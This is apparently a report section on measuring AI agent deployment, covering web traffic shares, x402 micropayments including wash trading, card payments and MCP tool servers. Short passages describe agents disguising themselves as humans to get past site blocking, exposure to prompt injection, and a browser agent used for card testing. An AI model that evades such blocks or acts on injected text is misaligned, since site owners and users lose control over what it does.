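Cloudflare, a network company, stands between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks for more than 20% of the web. It has four main kinds of evidence about who sent a request:

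- The user agent is a line of text in which a program names itself, such as "GPTBot" for OpenAI's training crawler. Anyone can copy the name.
- The address range is the set of internet addresses that a bot's operator publishes. Cloudflare can check whether a request that claims to be from GPTBot comes from one of OpenAI's addresses.
- Behaviour includes how fast the requests arrive and whether their technical details match those of known bots.
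- A cryptographic signature proves which operator sent the request, which a copied name cannot do.

According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots* (2026), a bot can earn verified status if its operator proves its identity by address or signature and the bot respects websites' rules. Cloudflare has to judge every other visitor mainly on behaviour. Its *Bot Management* describes a score from 1 to 99 for each request. A match with a known fingerprint normally gives a score of 1, and a machine-learning model produces most of the other scores. Cloudflare explains that its public dashboard, Radar, counts requests scoring 1 to 29 as bots and those scoring 30 or more as human. "Human" on Radar therefore means only that the software found too little sign of automation to count the request as a bot.

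### Four kinds of AI traffic

| Kind | What it does | Example | Acts on the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | Collects pages in bulk to train models | GPTBot | No |
| Search crawler | Builds an index for answering later questions | OAI-SearchBot | No |
| User fetch | Opens pages to answer a question someone has just asked | ChatGPT-User | Rarely |
| Browsing agent | Clicks, fills in forms, logs in and buys | ChatGPT Agent | Yes |

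Some crawlers do several jobs. For example, Google's main crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for both search and AI training. Only browsing agents clearly meet Staufer and colleagues' requirement that an agent be able to change things as well as read them.

Companies define agent traffic differently. In July 2026, Cloudflare adopted classes that group user fetches and browsing agents under "Agent", as Lee and Becker describe in *Your site, your rules*. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, treats ChatGPT-User as a scraper and reserves "agentic" for systems that navigate pages, complete forms and carry out transactions.

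The measured share of agent traffic depends heavily on how agents are defined. In HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), training crawlers made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic in 2025 and scrapers 31.9%, which leaves about 0.6% for agents. ChatGPT-User alone accounted for 31.8%. Counting it as an agent, as Cloudflare's definition does, would raise the agentic share to over 32%, more than 50 times as high.

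### The claim that agents passed humans in June 2026

On 3 June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that agentic traffic was growing so fast that bots had passed human traffic "for the first time in the Internet's history". Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* puts the split at 57.5% bots and 42.5% humans. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) attributes nearly the same share to "agentic bots". Cloudflare encouraged this reading when Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear wrote in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that "agent traffic" had crossed a historic threshold, but their evidence was that more than half of all traffic was non-human.

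The 57.5% figure covers every kind of automation, including search indexers, price scrapers, feed readers and programs that check whether a site is still running. According to Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026), it counts only requests for HTML, the files that hold a page's text and structure.

People still made most requests overall. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on Radar's data, puts the bot share of all requests at 34.8% in June and 35.5% in the third quarter. When a person opens a page, the browser also requests images, scripts and fonts, which a crawler collecting only text can skip. The two June figures are consistent if a person's browser makes about two and a half times as many requests per page as a bot does.

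Mixing the bot share of all requests with the bot share of HTML requests produces false growth. FlowingData's *Bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026) gives the bot share nine months earlier as only 30% and raises the possibility that it will reach 90% the following year. But the 30% figure covers all requests in the third quarter of 2025, while the newer figure covers only HTML requests, and this change of measure accounts for most of the apparent jump.

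Bots had also led before June. PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic* reports that people made 43.5% of HTML requests on average in 2025, so bots made 56.5%. Belson (2025), in *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review*, puts the human share at 47% on 2 December. Bots may have dipped below half that winter and then recovered, but their June share was only one percentage point above the 2025 average. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, notes that, according to the French technology company Thales, bots overtook people in 2023.

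Little of the traffic came from agents, according to Cloudflare's own breakdown. Weiss and colleagues report that in June 52% of requests from crawlers with an identified purpose were for AI training and more than 36% came from mixed-use crawlers such as Googlebot, leaving less than 12% for everything else. For the third quarter, TechnologyChecker reports 47.6% for training, 38.9% for mixed purposes, 8.3% for search and 3.7% for user fetches, which Cloudflare calls "user action".

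In 2025, AI bots and Googlebot together made 8.7% of HTML requests. If that share still held and user fetches were 3.7% of those requests, they would make up roughly 0.3% of all HTML requests. This estimate is probably too low, because the 3.7% figure doesn't fit another Radar series. In September, Anthropic's user-directed agent alone made 5.7% of requests from all verified bots, so its share among AI bots should have been even higher. The chart of purposes may leave this agent out. But even ten times as many user fetches would make up only about 3% of HTML requests.

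User-action crawling has still grown quickly. Belson reports in the headline findings that it increased more than 15-fold in 2025, and in the detailed account that it increased over 21-fold between January and early December. It started as the smallest of the three single-purpose categories, and at one point training crawlers made 32 times as many requests. The growth closely followed that of ChatGPT-User, whose traffic dipped from June to August, when many students and office workers were away. The increase therefore seems to come from people asking chatbots more questions that need a web search. This is a real change in how people use AI, but it mostly involves reading.

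### What 7,851% growth means

HUMAN Security's platform processed more than one quadrillion interactions in 2025, that is, a million billion. The company reports that traffic from AI agents and agentic browsers (browsers with an agent built in) grew 7,851% year over year. Growth of 100% means a doubling, so in general:

Multiple of the starting level = 1 + growth in per cent / 100

Growth of 7,851% means that agentic traffic reached about 79.5 times its starting level. That could be an increase from 1,000 requests to about 80,000, or from a billion to about 80 billion. HUMAN Security itself says that agentic traffic started from a very low base.

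The company's other figures allow a comparison between growth rates and the amount of traffic added. The table scales all figures so that AI-driven requests in December 2025 total 1,000. The January figures for crawlers and scrapers are calculated from the published growth rates.

| | January 2025 | December 2025 | Growth | Requests added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawlers | 314 | 740 | 136% | 426 |
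| Scrapers | 34 | 240 | 597% | 206 |
| Agents | Below 1 | 17 | 7,851% (year over year) | About 17 |

The slowest-growing category added about 25 times as many requests as the fastest-growing one.

The 17 requests in 1,000 are the report's 1.7% agentic share of AI-driven traffic in December, not of all web traffic. MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026) quotes a HUMAN Security executive as saying that about 2% of the online traffic it observed was agentic. That can't be right if "online traffic" means everything on the platform. The platform's quadrillion interactions a year come to about 83 trillion a month, and 2% of that is more than 1.6 trillion. Yet HUMAN Security counted fewer than 4.5 million agentic requests a month in August 2025, after a 14-fold rise since January. That is about one in 18 million interactions. Agentic traffic grew several-fold again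 by November, and an interaction may not be the same unit as a request, but neither fact comes close to explaining the difference. The executive probably meant 2% of AI-driven traffic.

Absolute counts also depend on how "AI agent" is defined. TechIntelPro's *DataDome report finds most organizations flying blind* reports that DataDome, another bot-detection company, recorded 7.9 billion "AI agent" requests in January and February 2026. This count covers different customers but also appears to include crawlers, since DataDome's examples of known agents include Meta's training crawler.

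A single product can drive the growth in agentic traffic. HUMAN Security found that ChatGPT Agent generated 88% of this traffic in July 2025, the month OpenAI released it. By September, Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, generated 51%. A threshold for agentic traffic set that summer would mainly have detected product launches.

### What agents do on the sites they visit

Which pages agents open is a better guide to risk than how many they open. In 2025, 77% of the agentic activity that HUMAN Security observed was on product and search pages, 8.8% on account pages, 5% on login pages and 2.3% on checkout pages. The company takes the checkout figure as confirmation that agents now carry out transactions without direct human involvement.

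An agent that visits a checkout page may fill the basket and leave the person to place the order, so the share of activity on checkout pages doesn't measure completed purchases. The percentage is also hard to interpret because it is a share of all page activity. If every agent looked at 42 other pages and then one checkout page, the checkout share would be 2.3% even if every agent completed a purchase.

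HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), a monthly series, brings the figures up to August 2026.

| 2026 | Change in volume | Blocked | Product and search | Login | Account | Checkout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Not given | Not given | 69.6% | 9.2% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| June | +14.8% | 21.3% | 79% | 5.4% | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| July | −3.8% | 17.5% | 76% | 7.0% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| August | +27% | 21.9% | 80% | 5.5% | 7.1% | 2.1% |

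As with the automation share, the percentage can fall while the count rises. Between July and August, the checkout share fell from 2.6% to 2.1%, but volume grew 27%, so the number of checkout requests rose by about 3%. Requests for account pages rose by about 41%. HUMAN Security suggests that people prefer to log in themselves but are becoming more willing to let agents manage their accounts afterwards.

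Anyone who used total agentic traffic to track agent shopping from April to August would probably have got the direction wrong. Traffic rose by about a third, allowing for the 4.3% fall that HUMAN Security reported for May, while checkout requests fell by about a tenth. Some of that difference may come from a change in coverage, since the April edition describes its data as coming from the company's whole platform and later editions name one product.

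The totals also include requests that websites refused. Blocking rose in August, so requests that got through increased by about 20%, compared with 27% for all requests.

### What page requests leave out

A count of HTML requests leaves out much of the work agents do, such as writing code, editing files on a company's own computers or calling an API. Software engineering, which made up much of Anthropic's sample of tool calls, takes place mostly outside websites.

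Companies are moving more of agents' work to APIs. Osmonbekov reports that agents send 70% of the commands used to access data through the API of Stripe, a payments company. At Alpaca, a brokerage that offers trading through an API, agents' share of calls rose from single digits in the last quarter of 2025 to 30% in the first quarter of 2026. If a shopping agent switches from clicking through a shop's pages to calling its API, its page requests fall to zero, though it may be buying more.

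Agents' reading inflates the traffic count. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, IBM researcher Sandi Besen says that one question to a research agent can set off around 20 searches. Reading can expose an agent to prompt injection, but the harm comes from what the agent does next, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the website's records won't show that action.

Serious misuse can involve very few requests. HUMAN Security describes someone using a browser agent to test which of several payment cards worked, as thieves do with stolen cards. Over two sessions, the agent tried 11 times to add a card and six times to pay, then turned to redeeming loyalty points. Those 17 attempts would not noticeably change agents' monthly share of traffic, but the shop could find the pattern in its own records.

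Coverage is also uneven across sectors. Online shops, media and travel sites received 98.5% of the agentic traffic HUMAN Security observed in August, and financial services received 0.4%. These figures depend partly on which companies buy HUMAN Security's products, so they are poor evidence about the risk of a bank run by AI agents.

### Agents that pass as people and scrapers that pose as agents

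Browser-based agents made up about 71% of the agentic traffic that HUMAN Security identified in April. The company says their user agents, cookies and usage patterns closely resemble those of human visitors. An agent that controls someone's ordinary copy of Chrome may also use that person's IP address and existing logins. Detection companies can count only the agents they recognise, so their totals are probably too low by an unknown amount.

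When websites block agents, developers have a reason to disguise them. Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September 2026, sites new to Cloudflare would by default block agents on pages with advertisements. An agent that would be blocked if it identified itself can get in by passing as a person. If developers respond by disguising their agents, the measured share of traffic from agents could fall while real use rises.

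Detection systems also mistake people for bots. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study that found that detection systems wrongly obstructed 7% to 15% of real traffic. Cloudflare's error rate may be much lower, but if it had counted 15% of people's requests as bot requests and no bot requests as human, the true human share in June would have been 50% (42.5% / 0.85) instead of 42.5%.

Scrapers have the opposite incentive, to pose as well-known AI bots that websites let in. HUMAN Security found that a significant portion of requests claiming to come from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots came from other operators' systems. DataDome counted 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta's crawler and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT-User's. If those counts cover the same two months as its 7.9 billion requests, they amount to only about 0.3% of the total, so the fakes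 it detected barely affect the overall volume, though they could distort the count for a rarely seen agent more. Websites can expose an impostor by checking its address or signature, but these checks don't find agents that claim to be people.

### Who publishes the figures

Radar's data is free and updated daily, which makes it more accessible than almost any other deployment indicator. Outsiders can retrieve the numbers and check headlines against them, as TechnologyChecker did. The breakdown by country is less useful, because the countries with the highest bot shares, such as Singapore and Ireland, have many data centres. A government therefore can't use the figure to measure how many of its citizens use agents.

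Cloudflare also changes how it labels crawlers. When it reclassified them in autumn 2026, the search share for August fell from 16.5% to 8.4% and the training share rose by the same amount, though the crawlers' behaviour had not changed. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that this was one of two relabellings in three months. On 24 September, the overall bot share jumped by about two percentage points, with rises on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects another reclassification, and Cloudflare had not explained the jump by 1 October.

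The companies that supply these data sell protection against bots. Cloudflare also offers publishers tools for charging AI companies that crawl their sites, and HUMAN Security ends its monthly editions with an advertisement for its agent-control product. Both gain customers if website owners believe that agents are taking over. Both published the details that make their headline figures less striking, but this commercial interest helps explain why they put 57.5% and 7,851% in the headlines rather than 3.7% and 1.7%.

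HUMAN Security already sorts agentic requests by type of page, so it could publish monthly counts of logins, account changes and checkout attempts instead of percentages. If it also reported how many of those requests came from agents with a verified identity, and kept its definitions fixed, outsiders could see whether agents were taking more actions on the web or only reading more pages.

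## Payments started by agents

Payments look like one of the strongest deployment indicators, but the largest public record of payments started by agents consists mostly of transfers between wallets that appear to belong together. A payment record shows that money moved, how much, and between which accounts, whereas a visit to a checkout page may not end in a purchase. Spending money is usually consequential, so a count of agents' payments comes close to N × c, the number of consequential actions, at least where money is involved.

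Visa distinguishes two kinds of agent payment. In "macro commerce", an agent books a flight or manages a subscription for a person, usually by card. In "micro commerce", one piece of software pays another, typically well under a dollar, for something like a database query. Detailed public data cover only micro commerce, and the card networks have published very little about macro commerce.

### How an x402 payment works

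Most of the public data come from x402, an open protocol that lets software pay as part of an ordinary web request. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, launched it in May 2025. The name comes from the web server response code 402, "Payment Required". Web engineers reserved that code for online payments in 1997, but card fees made small payments impractical.

Suppose an agent needs the text of a web page. Firecrawl, a service that extracts such text, charges $0.01 per query, according to Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. The purchase would go like this:

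1. The agent requests the text from Firecrawl.
2. Firecrawl's server replies with code 402, the price, the address to pay and the currency it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorization, a message that permits a transfer of one cent to that address. The agent repeats its request with the authorization attached.
4. A facilitator, a company that processes these payments, checks the signature and submits the transfer to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. The facilitator pays the ledger's transaction fee, known as gas.
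5. One cent of USDC moves from the agent's wallet to Firecrawl's, and Firecrawl sends the text. USDC is a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of one dollar.

Card fees make very small purchases impractical. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Stripe's standard US rate for online card payments is 2.9% plus $0.30. On a one-cent purchase, the fee would be about thirty times the price.

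The ledger records the two wallets, the amount and the time, but not what the payer bought, who owns the wallets, or whether an AI agent was involved. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis by the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, points out that anyone can write an ordinary script that makes the same requests as an agent and leaves an identical record.

The ledger also doesn't show whether a person approved the payment. Hodge describes x402 payments as going from the agent's signature to settlement with no human review, while CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that wallet approval prompts still block many autonomous payments. The ledger entry is the same in both cases, so these data contain no information about q, the share of failures that people catch.

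### Who paid whom on Base

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 280 days of x402 payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. Base does not label x402 payments, so they counted USDC transfers that used a signed authorization and came through one of 30 known facilitators. They found 136,708,672 completed payments worth $44.1 million in total.

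The dollar total depends heavily on which transfers are counted. Dropping the facilitator condition would have raised the count by less than 3%, to 140.3 million, but it would have raised the value to $772 million. Counting every USDC transfer sent from any address that had ever relayed such a payment would have given a total of $42.3 billion.

The researchers then looked for wash trading, or trading with oneself to make a market look busy. The usual warning signs don't work well here because genuine customers are also bots.

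| Usual warning sign | Why a genuine agent may show it too |
|---|---|
| Rapid payments at all hours | Agents are automated |
| Identical small amounts | Sellers charge a fixed price per request |
| Many wallets with one source of funds | Companies that supply agents' wallets fill them from a central account |
| Payments at exact intervals | People schedule agents to run at set times |

One test that still works is whether the money reaches anyone outside the payer's control. Suppose a company puts $50 into each of 100 wallets and spends it all on weather data. If the weather service keeps the $5,000, the company has bought from an outsider. If the service sends the money back to the company's central account, the company has effectively paid itself, however many payments it made. Funding many wallets from one account is normal, but the seller in a genuine sale has no reason to return the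 money.

To apply this test, Ling and colleagues traced where payers' money came from and where recipients sent it. They grouped wallets into clusters if the wallets shared a dedicated funder or had addresses too similar to be a coincidence. They didn't link wallets just because they were funded from the same large exchange, since unrelated people use the same exchanges. They then sorted the settlements into three tiers.

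| Tier | What the ledger shows | Share of count | Share of value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or money circulates within a cluster and none leaves | 21.20% | 54.08% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to one cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside any cluster the payer belongs to | 15.02% | 29.09% | $12.8 million |

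Three wallets made most of the fictitious payments. In November 2025 they paid themselves 27.1 million times, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other on 28 November.

The largest internal cluster belongs to an operator called lnpay. Its funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and the wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's main address. That address received $415,765 and returned 98.34% of it to the funder. Ling and colleagues classed these payments as internal instead of fictitious because the remaining money left the cluster.

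That strictness makes the fictitious share a cautious minimum, but the internal tier is open to dispute. Internal transfers might reflect real sales when a company holds wallets for its customers, and the study makes no claim about intentions. Counting only the internal clusters supported by at least two independent kinds of evidence lowers the combined share of the fictitious and internal tiers from 84.98% of the count to 72.38%.

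Estimates of independent demand range from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The lower figure is the unattributed money that reached services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue, and the upper figure is everything that isn't provably fictitious. The range is this wide because the researchers couldn't tell whether the other recipients were private businesses with real customers. Even the lower figure isn't certain, since two wallets with no visible link can have the same owner. It may also include purchases by ordinary scripts.

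Ling and colleagues tried to narrow the range with a statistical model trained on people's judgements of 438 payers. The model labelled 88% of the unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured traffic. But Ling and colleagues warn that the people's judgements may reflect stereotypes about how fake traffic looks, so this result is much weaker evidence than the traced money.

The time of day was more informative. Many payers of advertised services made more payments at some hours than at others, while fictitious payers paid at an almost constant rate around the clock. This suggests that people's requests triggered many of the genuine purchases.

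The number of listings in the catalogue overstated the number of sellers. The 25,163 listings for Base used only 811 payment addresses, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. Two addresses accounted for 77% of the listings and had earned about $2,234 in total.

### What it costs to fake the count

Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million settlements for about $355,583 in gas:

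$355,583 / 136,708,672 = $0.0026, or about a quarter of a cent per settlement

That estimate uses 39 receipts from June. A larger sample, spread across facilitators and months, gives $142,996, or about a tenth of a cent each.

The person inflating the count doesn't even pay this, because the facilitator covers the gas. They need some money to circulate but get nearly all of it back. Lnpay's 31.6 million payments cost its funder only $6,917, or about one cent for every 45 payments.

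Inflating the dollar total also takes little money. A wallet that pays itself one dollar a thousand times adds $1,000 to the recorded value and still holds the dollar. The fictitious tier can therefore make up a fifth of the count but more than half of the value.

Token volume is far more expensive to fake than x402 payments. Adding 1% to OpenRouter's October token volume would cost about $4 million, while adding 1% to the x402 payment count would cost about $3,600 in gas. Operators also have a reason to fake payments, since public websites rank services by number of payments and promoters of some cryptocurrencies cite payment volume as a selling point.

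Even a small fee may discourage this. On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator, Coinbase, began charging for each settlement, and the monthly count fell from 43.0 million in December to about 12.1 million in January. Some operators were closing their campaigns around the same time, so the fee may not explain the whole fall. But at a tenth of a cent per settlement, the November campaign by those three wallets would have cost $27,000 instead of nothing.

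### Why the estimates disagree

Levine, an investor at the venture capital firm a16z crypto, compares three figures for the same 30 days. Bloomberg reported $24 million, citing the protocol's own website. Ledger data from Allium, an analytics company, showed about $3 million. A filter built by another analytics company, Artemis, cut this to $1.6 million by removing wallets that repeatedly paid themselves or passed money in circles.

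In August 2026, Splunk's *The Agent Economy* still gave the $24 million figure, which described an earlier period, as the total for the last 30 days, along with 75 million transactions. But Jin and colleagues, who collected their data on 3 August, found only 11.64 million settlements on Base over 30 days, worth $639,049. Other blockchains carry some payments too, but probably far too few to explain the difference.

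Several organisations have also published totals since the launch. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports those of Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics company.

| Source | Coverage | Payments | Value | What the figure excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base and Solana, September 2025 to June 2026 | 186.2 million | $53.2 million | Nothing |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | Nothing |
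| Chainalysis, in FintecDaily | Several blockchains, to September 2026 | Over 165 million | Over $50 million | Not stated |
| Hodge, screened | As above | Not given | $25.6 million | Self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers |
| Visa and Artemis | To 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | Wash trading and tests |
| Ling and colleagues, unattributed tier | Base only | 20.5 million | $12.8 million | Fictitious and internal payments |
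| Hodge, apparently by agents | As above | Not given | $0.15–1.9 million | Payers that look like scripts |

The unfiltered dollar totals are close, so most of the disagreement is about what to filter out. Hodge's screens are based on how many buyers a seller has, which is easy to fake. Lnpay's hub received payments from 337 wallets, so it would apparently pass every screen. Ling and colleagues detected it by tracing where the money went after the sale.

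Artemis keeps its filter's exact rules secret so that operators can't design around them. Four Pillars, a blockchain research firm, reports that the filter flagged an average of 64% of transactions between November 2025 and early February 2026. In late January, however, Polygon suddenly had the most transactions that passed the filter. Four Pillars found that 30 new wallets had made 91.8% of the 2.1 million payments it counted there, nearly all of them for one cent and to the same address. Each wallet made about 3,800 payments a day, and activity collapsed on 1 February.

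The recipient was AIsa, a platform that charges AI agents for collecting data from sites such as X. Four Pillars says the payments could plausibly have been either a large test by real agents or an attempt to inflate the numbers. The 30 wallets paid only about $19,000 in total, a small sum for making one blockchain look like the leader in agent payments. Tracing where the money went after AIsa received it might have helped to show which explanation was right.

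Artemis's published figures are also hard to reconcile. In the monthly series that CryptoSlate reports, transactions peaked at 4.85 million in December 2025. Twelve months at that rate would add up to about 58 million, just over half the 109.6 million that Visa gives as the filtered total. The filter may have changed, or the two figures may count different things.

Hodge goes furthest in trying to separate agents from scripts, using two tests. The looser test counts a payer as an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also requires activity over several months and either payments to more than one seller or an entry in a public registry of agents. The tests put agents' share of screened value at 0.6% to 7.5%.

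Both tests count repeated identical payments as a sign of a script, but Ling and colleagues consider them normal for an agent buying at a fixed price. An agent that bought only from Firecrawl, at one cent a query, would fail even the looser test. Hodge acknowledges that the method may miss single-purpose agents, so the lower figure could be far too low.

Averages hide the large payments that matter most for risk. Visa says the average x402 payment is a fraction of a cent, but its totals imply nearly 14 cents. The Chainalysis data show how a typical payment can be far smaller than the average. FintecDaily reports that 87% of payments were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base* reports that payments above $1 made up about 95% of the value by early 2026. The number of payments above a fixed amount, such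 as $100, would be more useful than the total number or value of payments.

### From the 2025 peak to autumn 2026

The monthly figures from Ling and colleagues and the 30-day sample from Jin and colleagues both cover Base. They use similar counting rules but different lists of facilitators. The October and January counts are calculated from the number of payers and the payments per payer.

| Period | Settlements | Payers | Settlements per payer |
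|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 4.0 million | 175,234 | 23 |
| November 2025 | 64.3 million | 118,764 | 541 |
| December 2025 | 43.0 million | 46,791 | 920 |
| January 2026 | About 12.1 million | 14,581 | 832 |
| 30 days to about 3 August 2026 | 11.6 million | 16,892 | 689 |

In November the number of payments rose sixteenfold while the number of payers fell by a third. A market attracting customers would normally gain both. Even October's high number of payers was misleading, because many of them had come for the launch of PING, a speculative token that people could get by making x402 payments.

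Dollar volume also fell, from $5.15 million in November to $1.19 million in May 2026, according to CryptoSlate's report on Artemis's data. The number of transfers then recovered over the summer. Cryptopolitan reports that the week of 17 August had 8.7 million transfers, the most of any week in 2026 and up from under a million in March. They were worth $367,950 in total, or about four cents each. Some of the new activity may be genuine, but a single pair of wallets caused the jump that Ling and colleagues found in June, so a rising number of transfers is poor evidence of new customers.

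The series is hard to extend into autumn. Ishtiaque (2026), in *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*, reports Chainalysis's total for Base at the end of September. That total is only 1.8 million more than Ling and colleagues had counted by 23 June, although Jin and colleagues found 11.64 million transactions in 30 days of summer. Chainalysis must be using a narrower counting rule, so joining its total to the earlier counts would make growth appear to stop.

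Payments may also be moving to other blockchains. Daodu (2026), in *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger*, describes one month's activity on a blockchain that neither Hodge nor Ling and colleagues included in their counts. The payments that Hodge attributes to agents still total only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which a single misdirected business invoice could exceed.

### Purchases by card

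Card networks handle far larger sums but disclose much less about agents. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but didn't say how many came from agents. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, called agentic commerce "very small" relative to the business.

Even a very small share of Visa payments could be worth much more than x402 payments. If agents had started one in 10,000 of those Visa transactions, at an average of $50 each (both figures are invented), they would have spent about $1.4 billion. That is more than 30 times the value of all the Base settlements in Ling and colleagues' study.

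Visa discloses its number of AI partners. PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that nearly 50 were in production in October and that Visa expected this number to double in the coming months. The figure shows how many companies can offer agent payments, but not how many purchases agents make through them.

Hobart-Williams reports an estimate, from research that Mastercard cited in July, that "agent-mediated" purchases make up 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value. This is the closest figure to a market share for agents. If it is right, the average agent-mediated purchase is worth about half as much as the average online purchase. How much risk these purchases pose depends on what "mediated" means.

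| Arrangement | Who approves the payment |
|---|---|
| An assistant recommends a product and the person buys it | The person |
| An agent fills the basket and the person presses "pay" | The person, each time |
| The person sets limits and the agent buys within them | The person, in advance |
| The agent spends freely from a wallet | Possibly nobody |

A broad definition of "agent-initiated" could include all four arrangements, while a strict one would cover only the last two. The two definitions would probably produce very different counts, because Mastercard reports that only one in ten people would let an agent complete a purchase autonomously. Product design also affects the size of the difference. Hodge describes a standard from OpenAI and Stripe that lets users complete purchases while chatting with an assistant, which suggests that the person still confirms the order.

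The networks are building systems that could tell these cases apart. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a token that replaces the card number and, according to Mastercard, ties the agent to an individual user. Mastercard says the system lets banks and merchants see that an agent is making the purchase, and that another feature, Verifiable Intent, helps ensure that the consumer authorised it. The company has a separate service for automated machine payments, so it could report those separately from shopping.

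Many purchases may bypass these systems. Currency Research's *Pioneering Agentic Payments Technology to Power Commerce in the Age of AI* (2025) notes that some agents type the user's card details into a website's checkout form, so the merchant may not know an agent was involved. A count of agent tokens would miss these purchases. It would also rise if agents switched from typing card numbers to using tokens, even if they made no more purchases than before. Mastercard is encouraging that switch, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

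Card payments are harder to fake in bulk than x402 settlements. At $0.30 in fees each, 136.7 million card purchases would cost about $41 million, more than 100 times the gas for the same number of x402 settlements. Banks also check who owns an account, while anyone can create a new blockchain wallet.

### What regulators could request

The most useful data to request from card networks would be the monthly number and value of agent purchases, split by whether the person approved each payment, set limits in advance or did neither. The networks may not yet have all of this data, but their authorization records could supply much of it. A breakdown by purchase size would show whether people were trusting agents with larger sums.

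Regulators could also ask for dispute and refund rates as evidence about p, the chance that a consequential action goes wrong. Currency Research imagines an agent that is told to buy size 12 running shoes and buys 12 pairs. The customer would probably return them, leaving a record of the mistake. If customers disputed one in 200 agent purchases but only one in 1,000 ordinary purchases from the same shops, regulators would have reason to investigate, although the cause could be fraud rather than error.

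Dispute rates would still miss many failures. Visa points out that dispute rules are designed for human-speed shopping with one clear order, while agents may make thousands of payments an hour and pay other agents in turn. Few people would notice an extra four-cent charge, let alone dispute it. Hodge adds that x402 payments are too small to reach most value thresholds in financial monitoring but numerous enough to exceed most count thresholds, so controls designed for people don't suit them. Adding up each payer's spending over a day or a month would be more informative than checking payments one at a time.

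For x402, the missing information is who owns the wallets. Coinbase relayed about 64% of the settlements on Base, so regulators could start by asking it for ownership records. Coinbase may not know who is behind every wallet, but even partial records for the largest payers and recipients could greatly narrow the range between $187,861 and $20.3 million.

Regulators may be slow to make such requests. Mastercard expects at least three G20 regulators to issue formal guidance on registering and monitoring AI agents by 2030, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard*. Meanwhile, Hobart-Williams reports that Visa expects automatic invoice payments between businesses to be among the first agent payments to see significant commercial use. Businesses often pay invoices by bank transfer, which neither card networks nor x402 would record. An agent bank run would also consist mainly of bank transfers, so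 regulators would need data from banks to see one developing.

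## The number and kind of tools open to agents

Someone has to give an agent a payment tool before the agent can spend money and leave a payment record. Counts of the tools that developers publish and install can therefore give early warning of a new kind of action. In the formula for uncaught harm, these counts bear on c, the share of actions that are consequential. They don't show how often agents use the tools or whether anyone checks the results.

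### How an MCP server gives an agent its tools

Most public data on tools come from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through this standard. It can run on the user's own computer or on a company's machines elsewhere. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, describe the exchange between agent and server. For an agent that has to send an email, it goes roughly like this:

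1. The software running the agent sends the server a request called "tools/list".
2. The server replies with a list of its tools. Each has a name, a specification of the inputs it needs and usually a description in plain language.
3. The software passes the list to the language model along with the user's request.
4. The model picks the email tool and writes the inputs, such as the recipient and the text.
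5. The software forwards these to the server in a "tools/call" request. The server sends the email and returns the result.

A language model only produces text, so its tools determine what the agent can reach. Stein calls the set of possible actions the agent's action space. For example, ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a Drive tool, supplies a browser tool and login details, or supplies a code-execution tool and an access key. Neither the browser nor the code tool is specific to Google Drive, so a list of an agent's tools may be a poor guide to what the agent can reach.

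### Tools that read, reason and act

Stein divides tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the model. Stein separately labels whether a server gives access to a narrow environment, such as one company's API, or a general one, such as the open web.

| | Narrow-purpose example | General-purpose example |
|---|---|---|
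| Perception | Search Ticketmaster for tickets | Search the internet |
| Reasoning | Work through biomedical research questions | Audit any website for accessibility |
| Action | Send cryptocurrency from a Coinbase wallet | Control a computer with mouse clicks |

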